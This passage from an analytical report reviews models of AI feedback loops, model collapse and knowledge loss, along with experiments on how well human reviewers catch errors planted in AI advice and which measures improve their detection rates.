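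The speed of retraining matters more in the model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In this model, people always end up agreeing, and the question is how far their shared belief is from the best available answer.

Each person starts with one noisy but unbiased observation of some fact. In every period, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to (the DeGroot model). The best available answer is the plain average of all the original observations, and the "learning gap" is the distance between that answer and the belief people finally share. A gap arises because some people have too much influence. If a majority group is twice as large as a minority, and people are five times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to an outsider, the paper's formula gives the majority's observations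 76% of the weight, although the majority is only 67% of the population.

An AI system then joins the network:

new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs.

People give some weight to the AI's output when they form their next belief. The designers choose how much each person's beliefs count in training, but they don't know exactly how segregated the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that reduce the learning gap across a whole range of segregation and reliance levels. They prove that a range of weights does this if retraining is slower than a certain threshold, but practically none does if retraining is faster (a lower ρ), because the AI copies beliefs that already overcount the majority and feeds them back before the distortion can even out.

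A fast system can fail this demanding test without doing harm everywhere. Designers who knew their community well might still find weights that work there. The theorem also assumes quite segregated groups, although the paper describes those bounds on segregation as a convenience for the proof. Giving extra weight to the minority is also an unreliable fix. When both groups rely on the AI equally and lightly, it helps at moderate levels of segregation but can make the shared belief worse when segregation is very low or very high.

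The paper also compares one global system with several local ones, using two topics and groups that each have first-hand knowledge of only one. A local system trains only on the beliefs of the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it most. Local systems improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

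This result seems to support the concern about many institutions using the same model, but it depends heavily on how the problem is set up. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, and others average in that zero as if it were an opinion. As a result, accuracy on the two topics adds up to the same total with a global system as with no AI, so any gain on one topic brings an equal loss on the other. Local systems beat the no-AI result on both topics, so a global system must do worse than they do on at least one. In practice, a housing official who knows nothing about home care would probably leave that part of the form blank, and a large model can learn which sources to trust on which subject. The more dependable lesson is that training a system on records from people with first-hand knowledge helps.

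### Accurate advice and the knowledge needed to check it

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how AI can cause trouble by being right, whereas in the models discussed so far the trouble comes from its errors. Good decisions in this model require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who put effort into understanding a case also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. They get no personal reward for that contribution, so they make it only as a by-product.

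AI advice about the particular case reduces the need for this effort. Each decision may improve, but the community learns less. The stock of general knowledge changes as follows:

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here X is the precision of general knowledge, e is each person's effort, I is the size of the community that shares what it learns, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Without new effort, X falls because old knowledge goes out of date.

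Whether general knowledge, X, falls to zero depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Let ε be the percentage by which effort drops when its reward drops by 1%. When X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, chosen effort shrinks faster than required effort as X falls, so a community that starts with too little knowledge loses the rest. If AI advice is also accurate enough, the community loses all its general knowledge however much it starts with. If ε is below 4, knowledge settles at a positive level, though more accurate advice lowers that level.

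If ε is above 4, effort responds strongly, and a 10% drop in the reward for learning would cut it by more than a third. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical and don't estimate ε for any profession. They suggest that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less responsive. By that reasoning, collapse is less likely among doctors than among staff who learn mainly on the job.

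The model contains no reviewers, but a reviewer needs general knowledge to notice errors. In the earlier office example, an AI model drafted 10,000 notes, 2% of them wrong, and reviewers caught 60% of the errors, leaving 80 uncorrected. If a better AI model made half as many errors, but the reviewers lost practice and caught only 20% of them, 80 would again go uncorrected. Later sections examine how much skill reviewers actually lose.

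One remedy in the paper is to make the advice deliberately less accurate so that people keep learning. In the model this can raise long-run welfare, but an office that adopted it would knowingly give some of today's claimants worse decisions. Pooling knowledge across a larger community also raises welfare, without making those decisions worse. The baseline model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In a version where AI generates some, as it can in fields with automatic checks such as formal mathematics, knowledge no longer falls to zero, but few decisions about welfare benefits have such checks.

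### Data that depend on the system's own decisions

An institution can also mislead itself without any retraining on AI text, if its system decides where people look for evidence. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. Their model is an urn, a container of coloured balls that stands for the police database:

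1. A city has two areas, A and B. Red balls in the urn stand for recorded crimes in A, and black balls for recorded crimes in B.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. Its colour decides which area the only officer patrols.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, the police add another ball of that colour.
4. Nobody records anything about the area that the officer did not visit.

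If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each receives settles at a random level, and the police never learn that the rates are the same. The starting balls determine how likely each split is. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

If the rates differ even slightly, the outcome is worse. With a crime rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, area B should get 52.4% of the patrols, but in the model it eventually gets all of them. When the urn is evenly split, 52.4% of new balls are expected to be black, the colour that represents B. This rises to 62.3% once 60% of the balls in the urn are black, and to 90.8% at 90%. B's expected share of new balls is always a little higher than its current share of the urn, so its share keeps rising. The officer records every crime accurately, so the bias comes entirely from where the officer goes.

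Reports from residents change this, because residents can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, and residents report crimes at the true rate, area A ends up with 46.4% of the patrols instead of zero, close to its correct share of 47.6%. In this example, data gathered independently of the system's decisions remove nearly all of the error.

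Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction for the crimes that officers discover. If the police send 90% of patrols to one area and 10% to another, they should randomly discard 90% of the crimes discovered in the first area and 10% of those discovered in the second. The remaining records then reflect the crime rates rather than the patrol schedule. The researchers tested this on PredPol, a commercial system, using data from Oakland, California. In simulations of a year of policing, PredPol's allocations varied wildly from run to run. With the correction, they stayed around the right proportion but were still noisy.

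The correction requires the police to know how likely they were to visit each area. It also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate in the areas they visit, so it could not undo a habit of overlooking offences in one neighbourhood. The good result with residents' reports depends on a similar assumption, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reporting varies by area and type of crime.

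A welfare office faces the same problem if it investigates only the claims that its software flags as suspicious. It will find fraud only among those claims, so its findings will seem to confirm the software's choices. Complaints correspond to the residents' reports, but only if people know about the error and feel able to complain. The office could instead investigate some claims at random, whether or not the software flags them. This resembles a version of the urn model in which the officer picks an area by coin toss and the recorded rates become accurate.

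### Model collapse and original data

The best-known warning about feedback concerned "model collapse", which researchers began to describe around 2023. In model collapse, generative models get worse as developers train each generation on the output of the last. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts the finding by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues that rare events disappear first and the outputs later narrow to a small range. In public records, the rare events are unusual families, so the early loss is more worrying than the later narrowing.

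Those early experiments mostly replaced the old training data in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with adding the new data to the old. The researchers trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, with each model writing the stories for the next. The models' error on test stories rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the stories. Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown, for a simple statistical model, that error grows steadily when new data replace the old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended that argument to prove that the error never exceeds a fixed limit when the old data are kept.

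GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed reference, whoever wrote it. But the largest language model had only 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and image models trained in the same way still got slowly worse. Even when an error stays within a limit, it can be larger than necessary. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if developers train only on synthetic data, and keeping a high enough proportion of real data is critical for stability.

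Adding accurate original data to Bos and Bosi's model has the same effect as filtering. The unstable example would become stable if about 8% of the new material in each retraining were free of distortion. Their own equation includes no such material, since it carries over only the AI's old error from the past. An office can supply accurate original data if it keeps its recordings and not just the approved notes.

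Developers can also have someone check the synthetic data before they train on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with an image model trained on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. They retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images, keeping only those that a verifier accepted. By the end, its digits were about as clear as those of a model trained on all 60,000 pictures. Without the verifier, the images deteriorated badly. But the researchers proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated retraining moves the model towards the verifier's beliefs. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. The verifier's strictness affects how fast this happens, but not where the model ends up.

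The same would apply to reviewers whose corrections developers use as training data. If the reviewers are caseworkers who regularly mistake visitors for residents, the model will learn to make the same mistake, and they will then find nothing to correct in those cases. A falling number of corrections could mean that the model has improved or that it has learned the reviewers' errors.

Checking also gets harder as valid results become rarer, a problem that *NOVA* (2026) analyses for scientific discovery by AI. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 findings, of which 100 are valid, and a checker accepts all the valid ones and 5% of the invalid ones. The checker accepts 145 findings, and 31% of them are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 are valid, the same checker accepts about 60, and 83% of them are wrong. To get back to 31%, the checker would have to accept only about 0.5% of the invalid findings,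 a tenth of the original rate.

### Finding out which side of the threshold an institution is on

Models like these can show that a threshold exists, what it depends on and which changes push a system towards it, but not whether a real institution is above or below it. That depends on parameter values, which nobody derives from theory. Even moderate uncertainty about these values can leave the question unanswered. If an auditor knew only that k was between 1.2 and 1.8 and c between 0.3 and 0.5, then k(1 − c) could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.26.

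An average correction rate can also hide growth in some kinds of error. Suppose k is 1.5 and people correct 40% of copies overall, so that errors seem to shrink by 10% a cycle. Suppose also that half the errors are conspicuous, like a wrong date of birth, and people correct 70% of them. The other half are plausible, like the line about Mr Hale's daughter, and people correct only 10%. The conspicuous errors would die out quickly, but the plausible ones would grow by 35% a cycle and make up nearly all the errors in the files within a few cycles. An institution therefore needs separate estimates for different kinds of error.

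Long-range forecasts from such models deserve little trust. Bos and Bosi's equations are an approximation for beliefs close to the truth, so they can indicate that errors will start to grow, but not how far. People would probably change their behaviour as errors became obvious, for instance by checking more or abandoning the system. That would slow the growth of obvious errors but have little effect on those that nobody notices.

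Few files show which later decisions relied on an entry, so k is hard to estimate. The detection rate is easier to estimate because researchers can measure it by planting errors.

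## Experiments on whether reviewers catch planted errors

In ordinary work, nobody can calculate the share of errors that reviewers catch, because the errors they miss go uncounted. Researchers therefore plant errors in some outputs, usually mix these with correct ones, and give them to reviewers. Since the researchers know which outputs are wrong, they can count how many the reviewers correct.

A low detection rate alone does not show that AI made reviewers careless, because that depends on the comparison group. Comparing reviewers who get wrong advice with people who get no advice shows whether the tool leaves them worse off than working alone. The difference will usually be larger if the comparison group gets correct advice, because those people were told the right answer. Researchers who want to test whether it matters that the advice came from a machine must give everyone the same wrong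 advice and vary only whether participants are told it came from a machine or a person.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Biro and colleagues had 20 physicians answer 18 patient messages using AI-written drafts, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without editing them, so the detection rate was at most 55% to 65%. It may have been lower, since a doctor who rewrites only the greeting leaves the error in place. The 60% assumed earlier for the welfare office is therefore close to the highest rate consistent with these results. The figures are also imprecise because the study included so few doctors. If eight out of 20 send a particular draft unedited, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all doctors who would do so is about 22% to 61%.

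*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% for physicians with error-free recommendations and 73.3% for those with altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The physicians' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the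 other group.

The 14-point loss probably understates the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. It is an average over all six cases, although only three contained planted errors, and NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the whole loss came from those doctors and those three cases, they lost about 40 points on each (14 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 0.7). However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of the loss may come from lacking the good advice that the comparison group had, rather than from following bad advice.

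Accuracy fell much more steeply in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong.

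### Whether a machine misleads people more than a colleague does

In a reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A colleague's confident but mistaken diagnosis may mislead a doctor in the same way. Neither the trial nor the mammogram experiment included a group that received the same errors from a person. Testing the objection requires showing reviewers identical errors and varying only whether the label attributes them to an AI or a person.

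Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, used such a design with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list stating which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers believed that a colleague had given the mark and the others that an algorithm had. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then decided on their own mark, and the researchers calculated the

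fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

A teacher who leaves the 5 unchanged has a gap of 3, and one who corrects it fully has a gap of 0. For harsh marks, the average gap was 1.39 points when the mark was labelled as a colleague's. The AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for the teachers' subject, region, experience and other characteristics. The raw difference was smaller, at about 0.20 points or 14%. For lenient marks, the average gap was 1.94 with the human label and 1.82 with the AI label, which was not a statistically significant difference. The confidence interval for lenient marks was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the label's effect was significantly greater for harsh marks.

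Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that teachers defer more to a strict AI grader because people read strictness as competence. The evidence for this explanation is weak. The teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own mark, so they may have adjusted the rating to fit the decision. The paper by Goulas and colleagues also attributes 73% of the effect of harsh grading to the AI grader seeming more able than the human one, yet it reports elsewhere that teachers considered the AI grader less able in both versions. *AI blind spot* also presents younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers as the most likely to defer. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious about this, because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap with those of other teachers.

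Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, did not find that participants deferred more to an algorithm than to consultants. Participants in the Netherlands imagined sitting on a school board, which ordinary citizens there can join, and decided which of three new teachers' contracts not to renew. A table showed a short written assessment of each teacher from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe. Some read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

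In the first study, of 605 citizens, 11.5% of those given the algorithm's scores dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9% of those given the consultants' scores. In the second, of 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. The third study tested 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm. Of those given the algorithm's scores, 4.8% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 8.6% of those given the consultants' scores. In all three studies, most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment.

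Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the affair made the civil servants warier. The results fit this explanation, since civil servants followed the consultants nearly as often as citizens had and differed mainly in how they treated the algorithm. Among those who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap between algorithm and consultants was smaller and no longer significant. But nobody had tested civil servants before the affair, so its effect cannot be separated from that of their training or job.

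The objection therefore holds up fairly well. Changing the label made people more deferential to AI in one version of the Greek experiment, made no clear difference in the other or among Dutch citizens, and made Dutch civil servants less deferential. The label's effect was also modest. In the adjusted figures, teachers shown a harsh AI mark ended up about 1.69 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.39 when the harsh mark came from a colleague. Part of the 1.39 may not be a response to advice, because some teachers might have departed from the fair mark anyway, and no group marked the exercise without a suggestion.

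However, label experiments test only the effect of a name. Participants saw a bare mark or score, whereas a language model writes confident prose, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it covers did not directly test whether fluent text makes people more deferential. Even if fluency has no such effect, a reviewer who trusts an AI's mistake as readily as a colleague's still approves the error. Whether reviewers trust AI more than colleagues matters more for choosing between systems. An office that wants to know whether AI drafts are making its files worse can test this by planting the same errors in notes that caseworkers appear to have written and seeing whether reviewers catch more of them than in the AI drafts.

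### Professionals who mostly disregarded the advice

Reviewers can also ignore good advice. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied hiring and lending, and its publications summarise the results differently. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 "applicants" in Italy and Germany, who did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two types of AI system. The "generic" type used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" type used neither.

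Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third of them worked alone, a third saw the fair system's grades and a third saw the generic system's. They earned more if the applicants they picked did more sums or repaid more. Those who saw the generic system's grades first read that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The fault was a general bias rather than an error planted in particular recommendations, and the experiment measured how much of that bias reached the final choices.

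The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says the professionals "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both statements are true, because the professionals seldom followed either system. Even when the grades strongly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They would have got the same result by following the grades in one case out of ten and choosing at random in the others. The rate was similar for both systems. The researchers' conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, therefore concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

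Kennedy and colleagues appear to be citing this experiment when they say a Commission study found that people oversaw algorithmic decisions correctly only about half the time. If so, their description is wrong, because the 55% measures agreement with the system's advice, and agreeing with a discriminatory grade is not correct oversight.

The professionals ignored most of the advice, but the generic system still moved their choices towards German applicants and away from Italians. A small, consistent bias matters when it affects thousands of decisions, and the professionals using this system made more than 5,700. The warning did not make them more suspicious, and on average they rated the generic system as fair as the other one.

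The accounts also differ on gender. The 2025 report's summary says that the generic system introduced a bias against women, but the detailed results describe a reduction in gender discrimination. Professionals working alone had favoured women, and the system partly offset this by pushing their choices towards men. Whether that push reduced or increased discrimination depends on the reviewers' initial bias. The switch to a bias against women appears most clearly among male professionals.

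Disregarding the advice also led to worse choices. Borrowers chosen with the generic system's help repaid about 110 points on average, while those it recommended repaid 120. In hiring, the applicants the professionals chose solved about 60 sums correctly, while the recommended applicants solved 65. Without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had chosen at random. The systems' advantage may be overstated, because the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants. Still, the results are a reason not to count every override as a caught error, since a reviewer who rejects nine recommendations in ten will reject most of the right ones along with most of the wrong ones.

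Two other studies also produced low figures. In a 2026 trial in lung pathology, AI assistance reduced accuracy in only 0.6% of observations. A comparison of people at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public suggests a low rate of automation bias, at least at West Point. Students and staff there differ from the public in age, selection and education as well as military training, so the comparison cannot show what protects them. The pathology result is stronger evidence that specialists can use AI with little harm, because it concerns their own kind of work. However, it does not establish what share of the AI's errors the pathologists caught, which depends on how often the AI was wrong. If it was wrong in 1% of observations, it misled them in most of those cases, but if it was wrong in 10%, they resisted nearly all of its errors.

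### Why the rates differ so much

The figures in these studies are shares of different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 35–45% sent unedited | AI drafts that contained an error |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 54–80% rated wrongly | mammograms with a wrong suggestion |
| Qazi and colleagues | 14 points lower | average score on all six cases, three with errors |
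| Goulas and colleagues | 1.6 points from the fair mark | average gap for harsh marks labelled AI; 3 means no correction |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | 5–12% followed the algorithm | participants facing a score that conflicted with a written assessment |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 55% chose the favoured applicant | pairs with a large difference in grades, whether or not the advice was good |
| Lung pathology trial | 0.6% lost accuracy | all observations |

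The same performance can look excellent or terrible depending on the denominator. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 notes, 20 of which are wrong, and miss eight. They have missed 40% of the errors, but only 0.8% of the notes still contain an error after review. If each reviewer sees four errors and has the same 40% chance of missing each one, 87% of reviewers will miss at least one. An office could truthfully publish any of these percentages. The 40% measures how well the check works, while the 0.8% is the error rate left in the files. Anyone comparing studies needs to know the number of wrong outputs, which summaries most often leave out.

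Some of the differences would remain even if every study used the same denominator. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc printed the score next to a written assessment that plainly contradicted it, whereas the radiologists had to find the contradiction themselves in an image. People probably resist wrong advice more easily when the contrary evidence is written out for them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers and still left an average gap of well over a point.

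The form of the answer may explain part of this. A teacher can compromise between 5 and 8 by giving 6 or 7, moving towards the fair mark without rejecting the suggestion, but someone choosing which teacher to dismiss has no halfway option. Because teachers can compromise on marks, an average gap of 1.6 does not show how many of them noticed the error. Half might have corrected it completely while the others left it alone, or nearly all might have corrected it halfway. These patterns would affect a student near the pass mark differently.

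The studies also differ in whether the advice was known to be wrong. The answer list made the fair mark clear to the Greek teachers, and the mammogram suggestions were wrong by design. The Dutch task did not establish that the low score was mistaken, so participants who trusted a supposedly 95% accurate prediction over a few lines from the personnel department may have been reasonable. The low rate in those studies is evidence that people do not automatically defer to numbers, but it does not measure how often they detect errors.

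Reviewers also resist advice more in some cases than in others. In the second Dutch study, 8.6% of citizens followed the low score when the teacher had a Dutch surname and 12.3% when she had a Moroccan one, whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. The evidence is thin, since the difference is significant only on a test that looks for an effect in one direction. Civil servants showed the opposite pattern, with 8.3% following the score for the Dutch surname and 5.0% for the Moroccan one. In the hiring and lending experiment, the professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, whichever system they used. An average detection rate could therefore hide a group of people for whom reviewers rarely catch errors, and the uncaught errors would be correlated even if the AI's own errors were random.

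### What short experiments leave out

Planted errors are far more common than most real ones. They appeared in half of the recommendations in the set that Qazi and colleagues altered, four of the physicians' 18 draft replies, and every mark that the Greek teachers saw. In the welfare office imagined earlier, where 2% of notes contain an error, a caseworker who approves 20 notes a day would see one about every two and a half days. She may look less carefully after a long run of correct notes, while experiment participants who have just found one mistake have a reason to look for another. If so, the experiments overstate how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary work.

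Low stakes could have the opposite effect on the results. The Greek researchers gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey, and no student received the mark. The doctors diagnosed fictitious patients. People may check more carefully when a mistake could injure someone, and a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test. But responsibility can make a tool more attractive, as it did for the Canadian judges and lawyers surveyed about risk scores. Real work also brings interruptions and queues. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, about three times the four minutes the caseworker had to approve a note.

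The experiments were also all short. A teacher who marks one exercise cannot discover that the grading system is always too strict, and a doctor who diagnoses six cases cannot learn which illnesses the model confuses. In the hiring and lending study, professionals complained in interviews that they had no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's were correct. Over several months, reviewers might learn from feedback where a system goes wrong, or might get used to approving its output if they receive none.

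## Experiments on what helps reviewers catch more errors

### When errors are rare

A caseworker who comes across a wrong note only every few days may gradually stop looking for one. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, a pattern called the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave volunteers a mock baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did.

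Specialists can also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports an experiment by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe in which participants missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. When targets are rare, people may stop searching sooner, require stronger evidence before calling something a target, or pay less attention to the features that would reveal it. But the effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

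If the figures from 2005 applied to AI outputs, a more accurate AI system would leave fewer errors in the records, but reviewers would miss a larger share of the errors it made. If 10% of 10,000 outputs were wrong, reviewers would miss 160 of the 1,000 errors. If only 1% were wrong, they would miss 30 of the 100 errors, compared with 16 if they stayed as alert as before. A 90% drop in the AI's errors would therefore reduce the errors left in the records by about 80%.

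For extremely rare errors, the benefit could disappear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At those detection rates, players viewing 10,000 images would miss eight of 100 targets if the targets appeared 1% of the time, and 11 of 15 if they appeared 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see, so frequency may not explain the whole difference. The figures concern how often each particular item appeared, which matters for an office whose 2% error rate consists of many different mistakes, each very rare.

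These experiments used images, and none asked people to check AI-written text. Skimming a note because the last fifty were fine seems comparable to ending a visual search early, but the percentages may not carry over.

### Adding more reviewers

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows that having several people check each output can lead to more missed errors. It reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, despite knowing the proportion in advance. A majority vote of seven students missed even more.

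The reason is arithmetical. If each of three people independently has a probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Voting amplifies whatever most people do, and here most people missed the cancer.

Letting a single objection stop an output would help. Two independent reviewers who each miss 51.1% of errors would both miss only about 26%. The real figure would be higher because people tend to miss the same cases. The rule would also produce more false alarms. The AI Act's requirement for remote biometric identification works this way, since two people must separately confirm a match.

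### Planting known errors

Most attempts to remove the prevalence effect have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one method helped people detect more rare targets. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

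In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the work instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, of which a tenth contained a T. The researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and circled it after the student answered. Students then found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays, while false alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

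The improvement did not spread to other targets. When students had to look for either a T or an O and every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested why. After seeing planted targets, students looked first at letters resembling the one they had seen most often, but they did not inspect more of the display. Their detection rate in that experiment rose from 68% to 76%. In an office, planting wrong dates of birth would therefore probably help reviewers find wrong dates of birth, but not other kinds of error, such as a visiting daughter recorded as a resident.

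Planting errors can also add a lot of work for reviewers. The first experiment raised the share of displays containing a target from 10% to 25%. An office with 10,000 notes, 2% of them wrong, would have to plant about 3,070 errors to reach 25%, which would add nearly a third to the reviewing. Planting fewer errors may still help, since as few as ten planted copies of a letter among 200 displays produced a small gain. Airports already use the method, with software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images and tells the screener immediately afterwards. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

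Epping and colleagues tested a related method with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an online platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A fifth of the cells that needed labels were cancerous. The researchers mixed in cells with known answers to give users feedback. When half of these feedback cells were cancerous instead of a fifth, users missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms.

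Asking for probabilities worked better still. Some users rated how likely each cell was to be cancerous, and the researchers used the images with known answers to correct the ratings, first for each person and then for the average of nine people. Before the second correction, the averages were far too low. About three quarters of the cells rated at roughly 30% to 40% were cancerous. Raising the averages reduced the share of missed cancers to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. When users answered only yes or no, the group missed 28%. An office could ask reviewers how likely a note is to be wrong and correct their answers in the same way, but few offices could afford nine reviewers for each note.

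### The effort of objecting

Approving a draft usually takes one click, whereas rejecting it means finding the correct version. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference matters. The researchers paid 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures supposedly extracted by an AI from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.

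Participants who had to supply the value accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject figures, right or wrong.

For a welfare office, an uncaught error is worse than a needless objection. The objection takes someone a few minutes, but the error can affect a claimant at one agency after another. This is a reason to let caseworkers flag a doubtful line with one click and leave the correction to a colleague. The office could also require caseworkers to do a little work before approving a line, such as selecting the part of the recording that supports it, though Beck and colleagues did not test this.

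How many errors participants caught depended much more on the kind of error than on their effort. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only if they understood the reporting rules. They spent almost exactly as long on wrong figures as on right ones, so a manager could not use reviewing times to find the errors. Participants whose first three figures were all wrong did no better afterwards than those whose first three were all right.

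### Time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI's estimates at least two weeks later. They had limited time for half the images in each round. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but did not make these reversals more frequent.

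The explanation lies in how much weight people give to advice, which researchers often measure as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose an expert correctly estimates 40% and the AI suggests 70%. If the expert gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.4, their own estimate moves to 52%. A weight of 0.6 moves it to 58%. Both count as one reversal, but the second is further from the correct estimate. The experts in this study gave the AI's estimate nearly as much influence as their own, and more when they were short of time.

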